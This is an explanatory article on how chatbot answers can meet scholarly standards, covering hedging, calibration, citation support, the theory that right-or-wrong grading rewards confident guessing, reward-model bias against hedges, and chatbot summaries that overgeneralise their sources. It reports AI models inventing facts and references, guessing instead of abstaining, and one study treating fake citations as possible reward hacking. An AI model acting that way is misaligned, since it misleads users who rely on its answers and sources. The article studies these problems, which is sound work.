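# Making chatbot answers meet scholarly standards: register, hedging, retrieval and citation

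## What a scholarly answer requires and how a chatbot can be adjusted

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary written language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of it. When people ask these programs research questions, they get fluent prose, often in the manner of an expert. But scholarly readers also expect each claim to be as firm as the evidence allows, and to have a source that they can look up and that supports it.

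An answer can sound right for a journal but express unwarranted certainty or cite sources that don't support it. Register, certainty and sourcing are separate problems, so fixing one may not help with the others.

### Register, hedges and boosters

Linguists use *register* for the variety of language that suits a setting. "Turns out coffee's fine for you" suits conversation, while "We found no association between moderate coffee consumption and mortality" suits a research article. The sentences differ in meaning as well as tone, since the first means that coffee is harmless and the second means only that some researchers looked for a link and did not find it.

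Lakoff (1973) gave the name "hedges" to "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". *Hedges* deals with categories that have blurred edges. Most speakers judge "A chicken is sort of a bird" to be true or nearly true, but "A robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin is a bird without qualification. On this account, a hedge adjusts how far a statement is true, which is not quite the same as how sure the speaker is. For example, "the treatment mostly works" describes a partial effect, while "the treatment probably works" describes an uncertain one.

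Later linguists defined hedging mainly in terms of certainty. From here on, a *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "may" or "suggests", and a *booster* is one that raises it, such as "clearly" or "proves". Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, treats both as parts of *stance*, the way writers present their judgements and commitments. Stance also covers how writers came by their information, which they can show most plainly through *attribution*, naming the person or work a claim comes from. Hedges, boosters and attributions together are *epistemic markers*, which help readers judge how far to trust a claim.

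Hyland searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, about 1.4 million words, and found an average of 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per thousand words. The rates varied widely by discipline. Marketing articles had 20 hedges per thousand words, while mechanical engineering articles had 8.2. Philosophy articles had many hedges (18.5) and the most boosters (9.7). Hyland argues that researchers in the humanities and social sciences control fewer variables and share fewer assumptions with their readers, so they have to concede more and argue more forcefully.

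Academic writers sometimes push their claims for reasons that have little to do with evidence. A sociologist told Hyland, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say." Human academic prose is therefore an imperfect guide for matching wording to evidence, and a chatbot that copied it exactly would copy this habit too.

The use of hedges and boosters has also changed over time. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, studied a different set of 240 articles from education, history, mechanical engineering and physics, published in 1960, 1990 and 2020. They searched for more than 200 words and phrases and then read each hit in context, because a word like "show" is a booster in "The results show that pressure drops" but not in "show all your work". In the 2020 articles they counted 147.7 hedges and boosters per 10,000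 words, 32.5% fewer than in 1960. Hedges fell by more than a third in all four disciplines. Boosters fell clearly in education and history, but the small declines in mechanical engineering and physics were not statistically significant.

Most of the change in the two hard sciences came before 1990, while most of the change in education and history came after. The choice of words changed along with the totals. "Probably" dropped out of the fifteen most common softening words in education and history, while verbs that point to data, such as "shown" and "found", made up a growing share of the boosters that express certainty.

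These figures come from only twenty articles per discipline per year, so a few unusually cautious authors could shift them, and the statistical test treats the words as if they were independent of one another. Other researchers have found different trends. Hyland and Jiang, whose earlier work Yang and Guo discuss, followed articles from 1965 to 2015 and saw hedges rise in biology and electrical engineering. The results also depend on which words are counted. Yang and Guo found more boosters than hedges in physics and mechanical engineering from 1990 on, whereas Hyland had found the reverse in both fields. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and Guo counted superlatives such as "highest" as boosters. Since no number of hedges per page is correct, a chatbot writing a scholarly answer has to get the strength of each claim right instead of aiming for a quota.

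### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely the certainty stated for a set of claims matches the share of them that are true. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It marks 60 answers "almost certainly", which readers take to mean 90%, and 42 of them (70%) are correct. It marks the other 40 "probably", which readers take to mean 60%, and 24 of them (60%) are correct. The "probably" answers are perfectly calibrated, and the "almost certainly" answers are off by 20 percentage points. Weighting each group's gap by its share of the answers gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points, which researchers call the expected calibration error.

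If the chatbot replaced "almost certainly" with a phrase that readers take as 70%, the calibration error would drop to zero without any more answers being correct. Since 66 of the 100 answers are right, a chatbot that attached "I am 66% sure" to every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, but the label would not help readers decide which answers to trust. Calibration is worth having only if the labels also separate right answers from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination.

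Readers tend to interpret a phrase as a range of certainty rather than the single number the example assumes. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had a commercial model write answers at several levels of confidence and asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest certainty that each wording seemed to express. The average range was 23 percentage points wide for English and 29 for Hindi. Japanese speakers read strong expressions as weaker than speakers of most other languages did. A chatbot may therefore need a word other than the literal translation of "probably" to express the same certainty in another language.

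A chatbot's hedging is *faithful* when it matches the model's *internal confidence*, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If nine answers out of ten agree, "almost certainly" is faithful even if all nine are wrong. Terranova and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that models assigned to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by repeated asking, then hedging words, and finally percentages that the models wrote out. Models evidently have some information about their reliability that their written answers leave out.

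### Existence, relevance and support

A reference can fail in three ways. The work may not exist, because a model can make up a reference with a plausible author, title and journal. The work may exist but deal with a different subject. Or it may deal with the right subject but not support the sentence that cites it. Whether it does, called *citation support*, is the hardest to check because the checker has to read the work and compare it with the sentence.

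The sentence "Physicists use significantly fewer boosters than they did in 1960" might carry a reference to Yang and Guo. Their article exists and is directly relevant, since it counts boosters in physics papers from 1960 onward. But the decline they found in physics was not significant, so the reference does not support the sentence. The mistake is easy to make from the abstract, which reports a significant decrease in all four disciplines for hedges and boosters combined.

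### One question, three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether researchers hedge less than they used to. A conversational answer might run:

> Yes, definitely! Studies show that cautious words have been disappearing from every field for decades. Journals want bold claims, so that's what people write.

The same question answered to scholarly standard:

Hedging appears to have declined in some fields. Yang and Guo counted hedges in 240 articles from education, history, mechanical engineering and physics, and found that the rate fell by more than a third in each field between 1960 and 2020. The evidence for the sciences as a whole conflicts, because they report that earlier work by Hyland and Jiang found hedges rising in biology and electrical engineering. Yang and Guo suggest that publishers' preference for firm claims may explain the fall, but they did not test this.

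The changes, one by one:

| Element | Conversational answer | Scholarly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Exclamation, contraction, "bold claims" | Full sentences, plain terms |
| Certainty | Booster: "definitely" | Hedge: "appear to" |
| Scope | "Every field", "for decades" | Four disciplines, 1960 to 2020 |
| Attribution | "Studies show" | Named authors and what they counted |
| Contrary evidence | None | A conflicting result, marked as second-hand |
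| Explanation | Stated as fact | Marked as an untested suggestion |

Only the top row is a matter of sound. Someone could make that change and skip the rest, and the result might be this:

> Yang and Guo show that both hedges and boosters have declined significantly across the sciences since 1960, a shift that arguably extends to education and history.

This sentence misreports its source, though it would pass in many journals because it has formal vocabulary, a real and relevant citation, and a hedge. The decline in boosters was not significant in either of the two sciences that Yang and Guo examined, and two sciences do not represent "the sciences" as a whole. The verb "demonstrate" is too strong given the conflicting studies. The hedge "arguably" is misplaced because it weakens the claim about education and history, where Yang and Guo found a clear fall in both hedges and boosters, but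 not the part of the sentence that lacks support. A program that counted hedges and checked whether the reference exists would miss all of these errors.

### Where users and developers can adjust a chatbot

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. They then train it on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This further training can favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. When someone uses the finished chatbot, the model receives the question along with instructions from the company and the user. In many products it also receives passages found by a search, a step called *retrieval*. There are therefore four ways to improve the answers: change the instructions, change the retrieved sources, check the finished answer, or change the training.

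The easiest way to adjust a chatbot is through instructions. ChatGPT users can keep the Default "base style and tone" or pick one of six others, including Professional, Friendly and Efficient. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. These settings adjust register, and OpenAI says the choice of tone does not change what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI tells users to expect formal phrasing, clear structure and business jargon from Professional, but lists occasional references for factual claims under Efficient.

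OpenAI's sample answers show the limits of adjusting tone. Asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT answers yes in all seven tones and never cites a source. The facts also vary slightly with the tone. Only the Quirky version dates ant farming to when dinosaurs were alive; others give "millions of years". Without a source, a reader cannot tell whether the dinosaur detail is based on evidence or was added to sound playful.

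Free-text instructions let a user make more detailed requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a user can save instructions that apply to every chat, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans. That is enough to ask the chatbot to name its sources, state what each study measured, and clearly mark anything it has inferred.

Anthropic has also moved away from ready-made tones. Its *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of Claude's Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles. Users' own styles become "skills", saved instructions that they switch on and call up with a typed command. Users can also write instructions for all their conversations or, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* explains, for a single project, so a literature review can have stricter rules than other conversations. Gemini users can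 save standing preferences under "Personal context". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example of a request for vegetarian recipes.

A chatbot can cite sources more reliably when it answers from retrieved passages. Google offers a research mode called Deep Research in Gemini, and Anthropic offers web search and a Research mode in Claude. However, a link beside an answer does not show that the answer came from the linked source. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes the links as leading to content "related to parts of Gemini's response", and adds that some responses have none. Related content does not necessarily support the response. Some links may not work at all, and Anthropic's help centre lists an article for users who encounter this problem with Claude.

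Gemini once had a button for checking an answer after it was written. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, the button ran a search on the answer's statements and highlighted in green those for which it found similar content. Google warned that the linked page was not necessarily the one Gemini had used. A green highlight therefore meant only that similar content existed on the web, which is weaker than support from the answer's own source. Google's newer help page on sources no longer mentions the button. Most users now have to check an answer by opening the link and reading the page.

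Further training changes a chatbot more deeply than other adjustments do, and developers mostly control it. Its effect on calibration is mixed. Terranova and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that models are typically well calibrated after pretraining, but that later training can worsen their calibration because the automatic graders it uses tend to give confident answers higher scores. In their own tests, training models to follow instructions made the models' internal confidence signals better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. The confidence the models stated in words or percentages became better calibrated.

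## Theory: why training favours a confident guess

Chatbots sometimes present plausible but false or unsupported statements as fact, in the same assured prose they use for true ones. Researchers call this *hallucination*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* that spring, offers the most developed explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Most of the argument had appeared the previous September in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

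The theory is that pretraining produces a model that will make up some facts even if every sentence it learned from was true. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" (*abstention*), but the tests developers use to compare models give almost no credit for it.

### Why a pretrained model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of judging what someone else has written, which looks easier than writing. Suppose the training text is a sample from a larger body of writing, all of it true. A tester mixes statements from that larger body with an equal number of plausible falsehoods picked at random, and asks whether each one is valid.

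Any language model can take this test, because it gives every possible text a probability. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues count the model as answering "valid" when it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, and "invalid" otherwise. The share of statements it misjudges is the misclassification rate. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

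Here the error rate is the chance that a text the model writes is false, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two comes from the two ways a model can misjudge a statement, by accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. Falsehoods share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it, but the model writes any falsehood it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice that share. Rejected truths fall below the cut-off, where a well-calibrated model gives texts the same total probability as they have in the real body of writing. Valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to falsehoods.

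The correction |V|/|E| is therefore small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other correction, δ, is the gap between how often texts above the cut-off occur in the real writing and how often the model produces them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because while a gap remains, training can easily improve the model's predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. The preprint's example is GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until it underwent reinforcement learning.

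If a person's birthday is missing from the training sample, the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. This is correct for the 364 false dates and wrong for the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of 50%. The bound is then 2 × 50% − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

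A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong about the birthday. But if the training text always gives the date, δ would be 1, its largest possible value, and the bound would no longer require any errors. Pretraining pushes a model away from this reply because it rewards matching the text.

### Facts that appear only once

Some things follow patterns. A model sees the same spelling rules millions of times and seldom breaks them. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. With at least 99% probability,

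error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and s is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If ten sentences about birthdays include eight about Einstein and one each about two obscure people, s is 20%.

Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they indicate how much is missing from it, though a model may remember those facts perfectly well. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday examples appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will belong to people who aren't in the training text, so nothing in it bears on those dates. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language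 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats those dates as random draws made after training, so no method of learning can predict them better than chance.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formula's correction terms lower the guaranteed figure somewhat. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is about 18% with 100 million training examples and only about 8% with one million. The 20% figure is therefore a fair summary for very large collections of text.

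In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also trained small neural networks on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made one network, T5-Small, less well calibrated and cut its false statements by about 40%, as the theory would suggest. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, hallucinate more. Early repetition reduced hallucination in those models by 8–10%. The experiments support the link between once-only facts and false statements more strongly than they support any particular remedy.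 Kalai and Vempala, who helped develop the theory, reviewed the article.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references don't fit the once-only account. Authors typically list their work on personal pages, in CVs and on publication servers, and other people cite it, so few titles should appear only once. Yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may be the cause, because it stores titles less reliably than a database would. The general bound covers this case because it applies whatever causes the misjudgements.

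They give two clearer cases of a model unsuited to its task. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard to count the letters in a word. A model that sees only the previous two words cannot tell whether "was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time when both are equally likely to be right.

The explanation is plausible for references, but it is untested because Kalai and colleagues did not measure how often titles appear in training text. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they also did not separate a model's inability to recall a title from its incentive to produce one anyway. The 2026 study compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but what counts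 as an honest reply differs.

If poor storage is the cause, looking titles up in a database should help more than training on more text. According to the preprint, though, a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing has a better expected score than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the preprint, gives the example of guessing "September 10" for an unknown birthday. The guess scores 1/365 of a point on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

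This effect appeared when Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer had one deducted, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

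The size of the penalty determines when guessing makes sense. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, t is 75%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. Under plain accuracy, which has no penalty for errors, the same guess averages 0.6.

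| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence needed to answer (t) | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.) A grader can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" scores 0.75 and an error scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

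Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an "open rubric" and tried on four commercial models. With a hidden penalty, a cautious model and a bold model may each suit only some graders. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under all of them, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this change, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many others that reward guessing.

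"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included multiple-choice science exams (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repairs (SWE-bench) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

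Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration as a secondary measure, but a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence. None of the ten uses citation support as its main measure.

The survey dates from June 2025 and covers only a few prominent leaderboards chosen by Kalai and colleagues, so it cannot show how all developers test their models today. They mention a newer "net score" that subtracts a point for each error and is used in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It is also hard to tell how strongly benchmarks shape models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark scores. They are probably right, but they do not measure how much hallucination results. In its summary, OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

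### What raters and conversation add

To train a chatbot on people's judgements, developers first train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, claims that raters often prefer a confident but slightly wrong answer to an accurate, hedged one, and that models learn to produce what looks like knowledge.

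Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a narrower bias in collections of human preference data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and boosters in 2.95% and 2.72% respectively. The raters evidently disliked hedges without favouring boosters, and preferred plain statements to both. The differences in frequency are small, and some of the hedged answers may have been worse for other reasons.

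The bias was much larger in a reward model trained on such data. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the openings of answers about capital cities, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with boosters 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86. They also found that pretrained models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained on human preferences did the reverse.

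Because those openings contained no answers, the scores could not show whether a reward model would rate a false answer above a hedged one. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this by attaching high or low confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models favoured the high-confidence versions even when raters had rejected the answer.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of hedges by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some right and wrong answers from four sets of questions. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the model usually scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one. Adding the hedge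 to right answers reduced the share that scored higher than a plain wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged right answer higher than a plain wrong one in only 46.3% of cases on a broad set of exam questions.

The answers were otherwise the same, so the reward models were penalising the words themselves. Fein and colleagues also removed almost all of the penalty by deleting a single pattern of activity inside each model. However, they tested openly available reward models, and commercial developers may use better ones. "I'm not entirely sure" is also a personal admission of doubt, whereas scholarly writers more often use impersonal hedges such as "the results suggest", which reward models might score differently.

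There is some evidence that preference training can increase hedging as well as reduce it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes preference training for a model that answers questions about images, using another language model's ratings. Across three tests, the trained model used "appears to" about twice as often as before and forms of "suggest" about three times as often. Whether hedging increases or decreases probably depends on who rates the answers and which hedges are involved.

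The raters' dislike of hedges comes from ordinary conversation. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by giving as much information as the exchange needs (the maxim of quantity) and by not making claims without adequate evidence (part of the maxim of quality). The two maxims conflict when the speaker doesn't know the answer. In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a visit asks where a friend lives and hears, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is too vague to be useful, so the listener concludes that the speaker cannot be more precise. A chatbot that names a town without grounds satisfies the maxim of quantity but violates the maxim of quality, and a rater who doesn't check the facts sees only a more helpful reply.

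Grice's account also explains why a chatbot can sound certain without boosters. A listener who assumes that speakers have evidence will take a plain statement as something the speaker knows. In a small trial by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people chose whether to rely on a chatbot's answer or look it up later. They relied on plain statements and statements with boosters about equally often, roughly 90% of the time. Training that discourages hedges will therefore make a chatbot seem more confident, even if it does not encourage boosters.

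### How far the argument holds

The theorems describe an idealised learner. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data and a single way of stating each fact, and note that relaxing either assumption would probably mean more errors. Their bound for arbitrary facts applies less well to real facts, which are seldom pure chance. A model can do better than this bound by using clues, such as a person's name to guess their nationality or a paper's topic to guess its journal. The general bound is also uninformative when valid answers are about as numerous as errors, since |V|/|E| is then close to 1.

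According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the earlier bound that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds a further assumption about probabilities. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem because its correction for sample size shrinks as the training text grows.

The bounds apply to calibrated models, and a finished chatbot need not be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. The preprint describes a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for a literature review.

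A language model can abstain even though it always has to produce a next word, because "I don't know" is also a string of words. GPT-5-mini produced something to that effect for most of SimpleQA. This answers the objection in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) that better incentives cannot work because a model has no mechanism for withholding an answer. A model may still not abstain on the right questions. GPT-5-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones, so its abstentions were far from a perfect guide to which questions it could answer correctly.

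Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A student collecting ideas for an essay may welcome a guess that is 60% likely to be right, while an author checking a reference before publication would rather have no answer, and both might type the same question. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any penalty for wrong answers greater than zero, so it doesn't settle whether to answer at 60% confidence. A model that does well when a test states the penalty would still have to infer the stakes in ordinary use.

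The scheme also allows only three outcomes: right, wrong and abstain. A date that is one day off therefore counts the same as one that is a century off. The preprint suggests counting a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a literature review with one wrong page number would count the same as one with twenty invented sources. The scheme also leaves out the graded hedges that scholars depend on. A researcher who is 60% sure would usually write "probably" and explain the doubt, but a model that is 60% sure should abstain on a test with L = 3.

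Forecasters have long used a scoring method that does reward intermediate certainty. They state a probability, and the penalty is the squared distance between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Someone who is 60% sure does better to say so, with an expected penalty of 0.24, than to claim certainty, with an expected penalty of 0.40. Applying this to prose would require deciding what number "probably" stands for, and the preprint notes that writing the numbers out can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

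## Text comparisons: how chatbots mark certainty and what they do to a source's caveats

If training penalises hedges, chatbots should use fewer of them than people do and should drop some of the hedges from any text they summarise. Researchers have tested the first prediction by counting epistemic markers in chatbot and human essays, with mixed results. They have tested the second by comparing chatbot summaries and paraphrases with their sources, and the evidence for it is stronger. Most models made findings sound broader or firmer than the sources did, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the task and the scoring method.

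### Chatbot essays and human essays

*Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compares 145 essays by British students with 145 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics, including fox hunting, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the EU. ChatGPT was running GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The prompts told it to act as an expert in academic writing and asked for essays of about 500 words in "a persuasive writing style". Jiang and Hyland searched both sets for 140 words and phrases, then read each hit to check that it expressed the writer's stance.

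| Markers per 1,000 words | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers, such as "unfortunately" | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mentions, such as "I" | 0.08 | 3.20 |

ChatGPT used about a third as many hedges and boosters as the students, and about half as many as Hyland had earlier found in research articles. But the students used far more than the researchers, and Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperienced writers may overuse them. Using fewer than the students is therefore not a fault in itself.

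ChatGPT's essays had 2.4 hedges for every booster, and the students' had 2.2. ChatGPT made more statements with neither marker, rather than replacing hedges with boosters. People in Zhou and colleagues' trial relied on such plain statements about as often as on boosted ones.

The word "would" accounts for much of the gap in hedging. It made up 36% of the students' hedges and only 3% of ChatGPT's. Without it, the students' rate drops to 13.6 hedges per thousand words and ChatGPT's to 7.2, so the students hedged about twice as often rather than three times. How words are categorized also matters. Jiang and Hyland count "think" and "believe" as boosters, although "I think boxing is cruel" can soften a claim. ChatGPT rarely used such phrases because it almost never wrote in the first person.

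Newer models hedge more, at least when a prompt asks them to discuss uncertainty. For *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) collected 75 argumentative texts each from experts, non-experts and language models. The experts had written for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and the non-experts for *Medium* and *Real Life Magazine*, all before ChatGPT's release. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors.

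Bakhshi separates markers that inform readers about the evidence from those that only sound thoughtful. "Genuine" markers include "probably", "may" and "judging by the biopsy results". "Performed" hesitancy includes calling a question "deeply nuanced" without identifying what is uncertain, or saying that the answer depends on a definition without giving the definitions. A language model labelled the texts.

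| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Groups of three parallel phrases per text | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Texts that end by leaving the question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models used genuine markers at a rate between those of the two human groups, but performed hesitancy at twice the rate of either. To measure rhetorical force against epistemic marking, Bakhshi combines the counts into a single score:

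divergence = (r × p) / (g + 1)

Here r, p and g are the numbers of rhetorical devices, performed markers and genuine markers per sentence. An essay of 100 sentences with 20 rhetorical devices, 10 performed markers and 25 genuine ones would score 0.20 × 0.10 / 1.25 = 0.016. The models averaged 0.017, the non-experts 0.012 and the experts 0.009.

Genuine markers lower the score only slightly. Deleting all 25 from the imaginary essay would raise its score only to 0.020, while deleting half of the performed ones would halve the score. The models' high score therefore comes mainly from rhetoric and performed hesitancy, and is weak evidence of whether they neglected to qualify their claims.

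Bakhshi did not check the labels against human coders. Another problem is that the prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it, since models asked to discuss uncertainty may remark on how complex everything is.

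### What a count leaves out

Even a perfectly labelled count would not show whether a hedge was warranted. Bakhshi's "genuine" category describes the form of words, and includes "certainly" and "clearly" as well as "possibly". A writer can use any of them about a claim that deserves the opposite. Consider two short passages:

> Smoking may cause lung cancer. A daily glass of wine protects the heart.

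> Smoking causes lung cancer. A daily glass of wine may protect the heart.

Both passages contain a single hedge, the same word in each, but only the second attaches it to the claim with weaker evidence. To tell the passages apart, a researcher has to compare the wording with something else, such as the state of the evidence or, in tests of faithful hedging, the model's internal confidence.

Counts across whole fields also cannot separate the influence of chatbots from older habits or firmer results. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that ten common hedging words fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, which it treats as consistent with chatbots removing caution. But *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging fell in preprint abstracts on AI, statistics and quantitative biology and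 rose in medical ones. Yang and Guo had also found hedges declining in several fields long before chatbots existed.

### Summaries that broaden a finding

A summary is easier to judge because it can be checked against its source. If a paper limits a conclusion to the patients studied, a faithful summary does too, whether or not the conclusion holds more widely. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) applied this test to 4,900 chatbot summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

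They looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a conclusion:

| Change | Source | Chatbot summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specified group or result to a whole category | At two weekly doses, dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
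| From description to recommendation | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered" |

Linguists call an unquantified statement about a whole category a *generic*. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which does not specify how many patients benefit. In most of the tests that Peters and Chin-Yee broke down by type of change, a shift to generics was the most common of the three types.

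They recorded an overgeneralisation when a summary's conclusions contained at least one of these broad forms and the source's contained none. Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them and agreed closely. The rates measure departures from the source rather than factual errors, because the researchers did not check whether the broader claims were true. Some of these changes are harmless, and science writers often use the present tense for established results.

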